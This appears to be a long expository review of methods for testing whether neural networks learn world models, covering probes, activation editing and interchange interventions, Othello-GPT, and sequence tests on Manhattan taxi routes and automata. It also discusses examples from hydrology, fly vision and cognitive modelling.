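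A twin experiment tests a model in a synthetic world whose true state is known, so the reference values are not in doubt. Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, ran a hydrological simulator for 200 years and trained an LSTM on its weather and river flow. Individual activations followed the simulator's soil water and snow, but the researchers describe the agreement as not very high. The activation they matched with snow declined much more gradually than the simulator's snowpack.

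They also trained separate networks to predict soil water and snow, and gave those predictions to the flow network. Its flow score on the last 80 years rose from 0.62 to 0.73. The plain LSTM had probably missed some of the information about flow contained in soil water and snow, even though parts of its memory resembled them.

### A larger test on British rivers

Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, tested one discharge-trained LSTM on 669 British catchments. They fitted a single linear probe for each soil layer, with the same weights for every catchment. For n measurements y and memory cells c, the probe minimised

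(1/2n) Σ(y − w·c)² + αρ Σ|w| + (α(1 − ρ)/2) Σw²

When ρ is 0, this is ridge regression apart from a scale factor. Lees and colleagues set α to 1 and ρ to 0.15, so the probe also had a penalty that can set the weights of uninformative cells to exactly zero.

The median correlations with soil moisture were 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77, from the shallowest layer to the deepest. The researchers' table labels these as training-period scores. The probe combines 64 cells and is fitted to 669 catchments, so it has little room to overfit, but these scores are still weaker evidence than a test on new years would be. The researchers left for future work a test on catchments that neither the LSTM nor the probe had seen.

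Two controls show how much of the match was specific to a place and time. In one, the probe predicted a catchment's soil moisture from the LSTM's memory of a different catchment. In the other, the researchers shifted the probe's inputs by 180 days. The scores with unaltered inputs in these experiments differ slightly from the main results.

| Soil depth | Correct match | Different catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
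|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In the 7–28 cm layer, a straight-line fit explains 81% of the variation (the squared correlation) with the right catchment and 58% with the wrong one. Much of the score therefore comes from weather and seasons that British catchments share. Neither control shows how well a probe would do on the raw weather or on an untrained LSTM.

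The soil record was ERA5-Land, the output of a land-surface model run on past weather, so the LSTM may share some of its errors. When Lees and colleagues trained a probe on satellite estimates of near-surface moisture, the median correlation fell to 0.64. The satellite estimates and ERA5-Land had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other. Probes can therefore fit either reference better than the two references fit each other, so it is hard to tell how closely the LSTM matches real soil.

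The probe tracked changes in soil moisture but missed the average level in unusually wet or dry catchments. Giving it each catchment's identity largely solved this, because it could then learn a separate average for each one from the labels. A small neural network probe also got closer to the averages, which the researchers take as evidence that the LSTM contains them. But the LSTM receives fixed facts about each catchment, such as its soil texture, and a flexible probe might use them to identify the catchment and memorise its average. Hewitt and Liang's control is designed to detect such memorisation.

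For snow, the researchers trained a probe on the 33 catchments where more than 5% of precipitation falls as snow. The median correlation was 0.84. They say this accounts for 84% of the variation in snow, but the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, which is about 71%.

### The fly's visual system

A model of the fruit fly's visual system allows a direct readout because each of its neurons can have a known counterpart in the animal. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, built from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome left only 734 parameters to learn, such as the response speed of each type of neuron and the strength of a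 single synapse between two types.

The researchers trained these parameters on film clips so that a second network could estimate the motion in each clip from the model neurons' activity. The second network received the activity at only one instant, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from real neurons. The researchers trained 50 versions, focused on the ten that did best on the motion task, and compared them with results from 26 published studies.

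Some fly neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. The ensemble's median response had the correct preference for all 32 cell types where experiments had established one, and the best single version was right for 30. The ensemble also correctly predicted that the neurons called T4 and T5 are sensitive to the direction of motion and that the neurons that send them input are not.

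In a control that kept the wiring but gave the parameters random values, the model still predicted the light preferences accurately but predicted sensitivity to direction poorly. The perfect score on light preferences is therefore weak evidence that training found the right parameters, though the result for T4 and T5 does depend on the training. The wiring also mattered, since trained models that included only how cell types connect, without the neuron-by-neuron detail, predicted activity poorly.

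The 50 versions had different parameter values, so the wiring and the task didn't determine the parameters uniquely. Predictions that the versions share are therefore more reliable. For example, Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that a cell type called TmY3 may detect motion without input from other known motion detectors. Recording from TmY3 would be a stricter test than another comparison with T4 and T5, because neuroscientists already knew about those two, and the researchers chose to train on motion partly because others had already studied it so thoroughly.

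### Human choices, response times and brain scans

This comparison is harder to make for the human mind because a general-purpose network has no designated counterpart for each mental process. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model fitted to human choices and then compared with response times and brain scans. *The AI interviewer* describes Centaur's training set as more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments.

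Response times aren't necessarily a severe test of a model's mechanism, even though they are a different kind of quantity from choices. A model that outputs the probability of each choice needs a further rule to predict times, for instance that people take longer when the options are almost equally likely. If the rule uses only the choice probabilities, it will give the same times for any two models with the same probabilities, even if their mechanisms differ. The measured times can then support the rule without distinguishing the mechanisms.

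Comparing activations with brain scans usually requires a regression from one to the other, and that regression needs the same controls as a probe. The natural baseline is the language model before it was trained on human choices. Without this baseline, a match might come from the words that participants read, which a language model could represent without sharing any of the processes by which people decide. The original language model may also have been trained on psychology papers, so it is hard to be sure that a familiar result was held out.

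A model like Centaur can predict people's choices well without explaining them. One way to test whether Centaur explains them would be to check whether it has human limits. People can usually repeat back only about seven random digits, whereas a language model has the whole string in its input when it answers. If Centaur worked as people do, its recall should break down at similar lengths and with similar errors.

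### When training data determine the hidden variables

None of these comparisons shows whether the training data would lead the network to represent the true variables. Identifiability theory studies when the data and the training method allow only those variables. Flow data alone, for example, could not determine how much water the catchment stored.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a guarantee for LeJEPA, a method for training an encoder, which is a network that turns an observation such as an image into a list of numbers. LeJEPA uses pairs of related observations, such as two nearby video frames. It makes the two lists for each pair as similar as possible while keeping the distribution of all the lists close to a standard Gaussian, the bell curve in several dimensions. Without the Gaussian requirement, the encoder could give every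 observation the same list.

The proof needs the following conditions:

- The hidden variables are independent of one another, and their distribution stays the same over time.
- Each variable is Gaussian, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
- Each changes by the rule z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is independent Gaussian noise and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable.
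- The encoder outputs exactly as many numbers as there are hidden variables.
- Training reaches the exact optimum.

The encoder can reach this optimum only if the observations preserve all the hidden variables, which single photographs of a pendulum would not. If all the assumptions hold, the encoder's output must equal the true variables up to a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits any possible output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts, whose correlations from one observation to the next are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. With ρ = 0.9, an entirely linear output has a correlation of 0.9. An output with 80% of its variance in the linear part and 20% in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Training favours the higher correlation, and every curved distortion lowers it.

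Rotation affects which kind of reading works. Suppose the hidden variables are the angles of a robot arm's two joints. After a rotation of 45 degrees, one output is proportional to the sum of the angles and the other to their difference. A linear probe could recover both angles exactly, but neither output read directly would match either angle. *DSReg* (2026) calls recovery up to a rotation weaker than recovering each variable separately, where only the variable's label and sign remain undetermined. Setting every variance to 1 also discards the original units, so the theorem could not distinguish A's storage from B's.

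Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within their wider class of worlds, linear recovery is guaranteed only when the hidden variables are Gaussian. Another theorem bounds the error when training is imperfect. If δ is the shortfall in matching the pairs and ε is the departure from the required variances and correlations, the total squared error is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For example, if ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, then D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11.

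In synthetic worlds that met the conditions, a linear readout from the encoder recovered up to 2,048 hidden variables with an R² above 0.999. The same readout from the raw observations scored between 0.73 and 0.78, so the encoder had made the variables easier to recover linearly. The researchers then used images of a simulated two-joint arm. R² was 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, with ρ = 0.99, but overall R² never exceeded 0.5 with recordings of an agent moving the arm towards goals. The recordings broke several conditions at once, so the result doesn't show which violation lowered R². However, robot data normally comes from this kind of purposeful movement.

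Choosing the number of encoder outputs is another practical obstacle, because the number of hidden variables in the world is usually unknown. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that the guarantee remains unproven when the encoder has many more outputs than there are hidden variables. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) starts from different assumptions and argues that a model that reproduces the joint distribution of neighbouring observations must recover the hidden state up to an invertible transformation. This transformation can be nonlinear, so a linear probe might fail even though no information is missing. The paper adds a training objective to make the part of the state that matters for the task linearly recoverable.

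Klindt and colleagues' theorem concerns the state, and they leave the effects of actions to be learned separately. The theorem also doesn't cover an LSTM trained to predict discharge, so the claim that the river networks track stored snow or soil water rests on measurements and experiments rather than a proof.

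## Changing an internal variable to see whether the model uses it

A probe can decode soil moisture from a network's activations even if the network never uses that information. To learn whether the network uses a variable, a researcher has to change that variable inside the network and check whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

Activation editing means changing a network's internal activations while it runs. The crudest edit is ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average. Ablation can show that the network depends on something at that location, but not what it is. Setting the activation to a specific new value is more informative, because the proposed mechanism then implies a specific new output.

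In catchment model B, a researcher could set soil storage to a new value directly. In most networks, nobody knows which activation values represent 80 mm, so the researcher uses an interchange intervention, copying the values from a run in which storage was 80 mm.

### Swapping a value between two sums

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed mechanism is that it first computes a + b, stores the result at a certain place, and then adds c. The researcher runs the network on a source input of 5, 1 and 8 and records the activation at that place. The researcher then runs the network on a base input of 2, 3 and 4, for which it normally outputs 9, and partway through the run replaces the activation at that place with the recorded one.

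In the source, a + b is 6, so the mechanism predicts 6 + 4 = 10. Other mechanisms predict other answers:

| What the place really holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| b + c | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| a alone | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| The final answer | 14 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

The swap can distinguish the two mechanisms only if the chosen numbers make them give different outputs. If the source had been 5, 1 and 7, a place holding b + c would also have given 10.

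Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the mechanism's. If the outputs match in 92 of 100 swaps, the interchange accuracy is 0.92. The researcher should leave out pairs of inputs that have the same a + b. The mechanism predicts no change for these pairs, so a swap counts as a match even at a place in the network that doesn't affect the output. If 30 of the 100 pairs were like this, such a place would score 0.30.

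A network may also spread one variable over many activations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use a method called Distributed Alignment Search, which swaps only the part of the activations that lies along certain directions:

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r is the list of activations, I is the identity matrix, and the rows of Q are the directions thought to hold the variable. Suppose the sum of two activations encodes a + b. The activations are (4, 1) in the base run and (6, 0) in the source run. The swap produces (4.5, 1.5), which has the source's sum of 6 and keeps the base's difference of 3.

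The method finds Q by training on many pairs until the network's outputs match the mechanism's predictions as closely as possible. Because this fits the directions to the swaps, just as training a probe fits it to labels, only accuracy on new pairs counts as a test.

### Othello-GPT and its hidden board

Researchers have used these methods most thoroughly on a network that plays Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

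In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as F4, with no board, colours or rules. The network, known as Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

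The model might have memorised the games. To test this, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences outside its training data. Memorisation could not explain this result, but a long list of statistical regularities perhaps could.

They then trained probes to read each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misread at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% they misread on an untrained network. Probes with a small neural network inside misread only 1.7% at the best layer but about 25% on an untrained network, which shows that these more flexible probes were not simply working out the board by themselves.

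To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time. Suppose it is black's turn and three squares in a row are empty, white and black, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, there is nothing to trap in that row, so the network should stop predicting the move unless another line makes it legal.

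The researchers adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output matched the altered disc, and repeated this in several successive layers. They then compared the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Half of the 2,000 test boards were positions that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have learned the right moves for them from examples. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones. If the edits had not changed its predictions, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59.

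Because the two lists have the same length, each illegal move displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means the network got every move right on at least 94% of the reachable boards.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled, rather than because the network stored the board in a complicated form, as the failure had suggested. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, against about 75% with black and white.

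Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × p, with +1 for black. A weighted sum of m and p can't produce their product, so a linear probe for colour would fail even if the network stored both perfectly.

A good probe score deserves some suspicion when the labels were chosen after earlier ones failed, because that is a form of selection. The edits supply separate evidence, because nobody trained the probes on which moves were legal. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. They could also erase a disc this way, which nobody had tried in the earlier experiments.

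| Edit | Average errors if the network ignored the edit | After step-by-step adjustment | After adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner after move 30 | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |
| Undo the capture of a disc on the latest move | 1.69 | – | 0.49 |

The experiment in the bottom row used a separate direction for discs that had just been flipped. Subtracting this direction moved the predictions towards the altered board, but much less reliably than the other edits did.

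Nanda and colleagues also found a sign that the network doesn't rely only on the board to predict legal moves. If it first computed the board and then the legal moves, the complete board should become readable in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often became readable first, even under looser standards for a correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so the network may use shortcuts that don't require the whole board. Yet edits to the network's internal board still had the intended effect after move 30. The researchers suggest that several mechanisms operate together, or that early layers make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

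### Many local rules

Knowing that the network uses a board doesn't tell us how it computes one. In 2024, Lin and others found a neuron that fires when A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, and then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a heuristic, because the opponent may have played A4 to capture along a diagonal, in which case B4 and C4 could still belong to the player about to move. A hand-written Othello program would instead apply one capture procedure in all directions from every square.

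In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules in every neuron. For each one, they trained a decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Many of these neurons detect a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal.

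The researchers tested the rules by ablation. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two patterns of discs that would each make a move there legal. They then zeroed the neurons that, according to their decision trees, responded to one of the patterns, and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases with the targeted pattern and 8% of cases with the other. These figures leave out the squares around the centre, where the method worked poorly.

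The difference supports the rules. But in about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after the researchers removed the neurons supposed to detect it, so other components must contribute. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maar on circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. Short local rules cannot describe this, so "a bag of heuristics" may be too simple a description.

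There is thus strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents the right board state, but weaker evidence that it has learned the right rules. A mechanism made of local rules can agree with the real game on nearly every board and still fail on an unusual position that requires a rule it lacks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven other families of language models on the game and compared how they represent it, which helps in judging whether the finding extends beyond Othello-GPT. But similar representations in two networks don't show that either network uses them.

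### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

Researchers who have found the variables a model uses should be able to predict its behaviour in new conditions. Huang and colleagues tested this on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five tasks. The model had to identify which of two people in a sentence received something (indirect object identification), judge whether a price falls between two limits (PriceTag), recall facts (RAVEL), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and follow instructions (UnlearnHP). The researchers then made changes that should not affect how to solve the task, such as replacing dollars with lira or adding irrelevant text. When they reworded the sentences about two people, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 71%.

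Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to predict which answers are correct. It takes the value of the relevant variable from the model's run on a new question and copies it into runs on questions the model has already answered correctly. If the outputs change as expected under the mechanism, the model has probably computed the variable correctly, and its answer to the new question is more likely to be correct.

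They compared this with the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the question. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Best score from the model's own probabilities | Probe at the end of the question |
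|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions. Its advantage was much less consistent without any change. On the unchanged version of PriceTag, the probe scored 0.955 and simulation scored 0.907, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. The probe had apparently learned a sign of correctness that held only in familiar conditions.

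The results are weaker where researchers know less about the mechanism. For MMLU, the proposed mechanism covered little more than the multiple-choice format, and simulation beat the model's own probabilities by only 0.04 when the researchers added distracting text. Some variables in early layers had near-perfect interchange accuracy but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly, probably because the model computes them properly even when its answer is wrong.

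### How edits mislead

Editing an activation can put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. For example, if two activations always rise and fall together in ordinary runs, raising only one creates such a state, and the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. Copying values from real runs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the copied values may never occur alongside the network's other activations.

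The researcher can check whether the edited activations are about as close to ordinary ones as ordinary ones are to each other. Sometimes an input also produces the edited condition without any edit. In the addition example, the swap combined a total of 6 with c = 4, and the input 5, 1 and 4 gives the same combination. If the later activations in the two runs differ greatly, the edit has done something besides changing the total. *Case Study*, an undated online assessment of the Othello experiments, also recommends varying the strength of the edit and measuring its side effects. A random change to the activations, of the same size as the edit, is a useful control for both.

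An edit can produce exactly the predicted output through a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use. Suppose a network receives a number x and outputs it. It has three activations, u = x, v = 0 and w = x, and its output is w + 2v. Nothing depends on u, and v has no effect because it is always zero, so only w carries x to the output.

Suppose a researcher looks for x along a direction in which u and v change equally. With x = 2, the activations are (2, 0, 2), and with x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Replacing the first run's component along that direction with the second run's gives (3.5, 1.5, 2). The output is 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 5, as if x had changed to 5. The same happens for every pair of numbers, so interchange accuracy is perfect even though w has not changed.

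The researcher can detect this by editing the parts separately. Changing u alone leaves the output at 2, so the effect comes entirely from v. But v never varies in ordinary runs, so it cannot be how the network normally carries x. Copying w alone also gives an output of 5, and w varies with x.

Makelov and others raised this objection to Distributed Alignment Search in 2023. Wu and others replied that the explanations still predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts. That defence is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to steer the network, but it doesn't show whether the network uses v or w.

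An edit may fail to change a model's predictions even if the model uses the variable. When Li and colleagues changed the representation of a disc in one layer of Othello-GPT, the probe at the next layer detected the original disc again. Nanda and colleagues likewise had to edit several layers before the predictions changed, and they suggest that later layers may still receive the old information from earlier ones, or that the network may compensate for the damage, as some language models appear to do.

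A researcher should therefore read the variable again in later layers after each edit. If the old value has returned, the lack of an effect doesn't show that the variable is unused. The next step is to edit all the copies at once, or to disable the suspected backup and repeat the original edit. However, editing many layers gives the researcher more ways to force an output, so the other two checks become more important.

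### Several explanations of one network

Even if every edit gives the predicted result, a different mechanism may predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR with simple logical steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and outputs 1 if either is true.

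The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for an exhaustive search. The researchers proposed two algorithms and searched for neurons that might represent each one's intermediate steps. They found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

They also searched in the other direction, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, then interpreting each part as logical steps. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. Most of the resulting explanations contradict one another about what the network computes or where.

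This is the same problem as with the two catchment models, except that the researcher can now inspect and change everything inside. It got worse as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of interpretations found by searching for working parts rising from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and their neurons. The researchers couldn't exhaustively search a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 working parts in its last few layers.

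Networks trained on such simple tasks have a lot of spare capacity, so the numbers may not carry over to a language model. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A network that has to do more with the same neurons seems to allow fewer explanations of each function.

The number of explanations also depends on how freely a researcher may translate activations into the variables of a mechanism. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation is unrestricted. A perfect interchange score would then be no evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm.

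Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations. Othello-GPT is an encouraging case because its representation of the board looked nonlinear until Nanda and colleagues changed the labels. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a variable in a pretrained language model that requires a nonlinear translation, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences contain some. The restriction is thus an assumption about how networks store information, and a researcher should adopt it before the test.

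Méloux and colleagues doubt that the remaining explanations can be separated by choosing the simplest, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation. A stricter test would also require an explanation to predict which parts of the network don't matter. If a group of neurons really computes XOR, removing the other neurons should leave the output unchanged, and disabling the group should destroy the output even when another group could have computed XOR alone.

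## Testing whole sequences against known rules

Reading or editing a variable requires access to a network's activations. A researcher who knows the true rules of an environment, such as a board game or a street map, can test the network using only its outputs. The usual test checks whether each predicted next move is legal, but this is weak evidence when many states permit the same next moves.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, with no early wins. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose each column can hold 1,000 discs and a model always gives every column a probability of 1/7. The model contains no information about the board, but its next move is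 certain to be legal in more than 99% of states, because so few states include a full column.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that if a model's set of legal next moves is exactly right after every possible history, the model must have the rules exactly right. The Connect Four model shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to models that are only nearly right.

### Two tests in a corridor

The tests that Vafa and colleagues propose apply to finite automata, which have a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which state follows each permitted move. For example, a robot might start in room 1 of a row of four rooms. Each move takes it one room left (L) or right (R), and it can't pass through the walls at the ends.

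Rooms 2 and 3 permit the same next moves, L and R, so only a longer continuation can tell them apart. The robot can go RR from room 2, but from room 3 it would hit the wall. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation separates any two states, provided the automaton has no redundant ones. There are two tests based on this idea:

- **Sequence compression:** two histories that reach the same state should permit the same continuations. R and RRL both lead to room 2.
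- **Sequence distinction:** two histories that reach different states should permit different continuations. R leads to room 2 and RR leads to room 3.

Suppose one learned model has no walls, so it permits both moves after every history. Another has the walls but doesn't count steps to the left, so it places the robot in room 3 after RRL.

| Is RR permitted next? | True corridor | Model without walls | Model that doesn't count left steps |
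|---|---|---|---|
| After R (room 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After RRL (room 2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| After RR (room 3) | No | Yes | No |

The model without walls passes the compression test here but fails the distinction test. The model that doesn't count left steps fails the compression test, because it permits RR after one route to room 2 and rejects it after the other. A next-move test after RRL would have missed this error, since the model correctly permits both L and R.

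For compression, a pair of histories scores 1 if the model permits the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise. Distinction has two scores, recall and precision, both based on continuations whose last move is the first to separate the two states. Recall is the share of the truly separating continuations that the model correctly permits after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that truly separate the states.

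The continuations of up to four moves that are possible from room 2 but not from room 3 are RR, LRRR and RLRR. The model that doesn't count left steps handles RR correctly but wrongly rejects the other two after R. Its recall is therefore 1/3, although a test limited to two moves would have given it a perfect score.

A neural network gives every move some probability, so the tests also need a cutoff. Vafa and colleagues counted a move as permitted if its probability was above 0.01.

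### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The researchers took the pick-up and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan in 2014 and computed routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. The first set had 2.9 million sequences that followed the shortest routes. The second had 31 million, with random delays added to the streets to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks, which took arbitrary legal turns. They trained a separate transformer on each set.

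For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of the transformers' routes were legal, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A linear probe on the last layer could also usually identify the taxi's current intersection, whereas a probe on an untrained transformer did so 10% of the time.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
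|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The low distinction scores of the two shortest-path models are hard to interpret. Those models were trained only on efficient routes, so they may give a legal turn a low probability because it is a detour. If that probability is below the cutoff, the test treats the turn as forbidden. This explains low compression scores less well, because the best route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

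The model trained on random walks provides the fairest test of whether a transformer learned the streets, since its training data included every kind of legal turn. It separated different states almost perfectly but scored only 0.50 on compression. The same model scored 1.00 when the comparison used continuations only one turn long.

Compression is a strict measure, though. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and a single disagreement in any of them gave a score of 0. If each continuation had 40 turns, there would be 1,200 chances to fail, and a model that disagreed with itself at random on about one turn in 1,700 would score 0.50.

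The scores also depend on the cutoff. In a smaller run, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the random-walk model's compression from 0.46 to 0.79, while recall fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. At a cutoff of 0.000001, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the model then permitted many illegal turns. Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that no cutoff makes the model coherent, but a compression score of 0.79 suggests a much smaller error than 0.46 does.

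### The reconstructed map

To see what street map each model's directions implied, the researchers asked the model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and drew a map from them. The procedure kept every intersection in its real place and used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an illegal turn, the procedure added a false street of limited length, choosing the one that fit the largest number of remaining directions.

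The map from the random-walk model contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that headed east, and many streets that would have to pass over others. About 20% of this model's routes were illegal. This rate was higher than before because random pairs of intersections differ from the pairs used in training.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and changed a random direction in 20% of them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan. This control is better evidence than the strange map alone, because it shows that the model's errors weren't like occasional slips by a driver who knows the city. It doesn't show that the transformer contains the strange map, since the drawing procedure determined where the false streets went. A transformer that stops tracking the taxi's position correctly could also make several errors in a row, and each might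 add another false street.

### Forced detours

The researchers then made the taxis take detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one and let the model continue. They always left a legal way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
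| Shortest with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Each score is the share of routes that remained valid. A typical shortest route has about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a forced turn at each one affects roughly a third of trips. The shortest-path model's score fell by almost a third, which suggests that a single forced turn usually made a route invalid. The random-walk model was far more robust, although its score fell to 0.51 when the researchers forced the legal turn with the lowest predicted probability on 75% of turns.

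The same contrast appeared in Othello. The model trained on random games was the Othello-GPT whose internal board researchers had successfully edited. It scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, while a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. With random detours on 10% of moves, 97% of the first model's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the championship model's. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a model trained on their games gets few examples of the positions those moves lead to.

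### Later work on the taxi benchmark

Two papers from 2026 used these tests again. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* trained models to predict the next several turns at once. This improved agreement between histories that reach the same state but slightly lowered distinction precision. An additional training method reversed that drop.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) changes how to read the low compression scores. In tests of the taxi model TaxiGPT, it kept pairs of histories fixed while moving the destination farther away. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although a decoder read the correct shared intersection after both histories in 99.8% of conditions. Across seven distance bands, compression was lowest where illegal turns were most common, with a correlation of −0.957.

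TaxiGPT therefore seems to start from the right place and lose its position later, in unfamiliar parts of a long ride. A failed compression test doesn't show that a model confused the two histories at the point where they met. Still, TaxiGPT made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides with forced detours, while a driver with a correct map would make none.

### Soundness and an adversary at chess

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids the cutoff by testing a weaker property, soundness. A model is sound if, after every legal history that permits another move, the move it chooses is legal. It doesn't have to identify all the legal moves. Theoretical work has shown that soundness is achievable under reasonable assumptions, even though no learner can be guaranteed to recover a set of rules exactly from examples.

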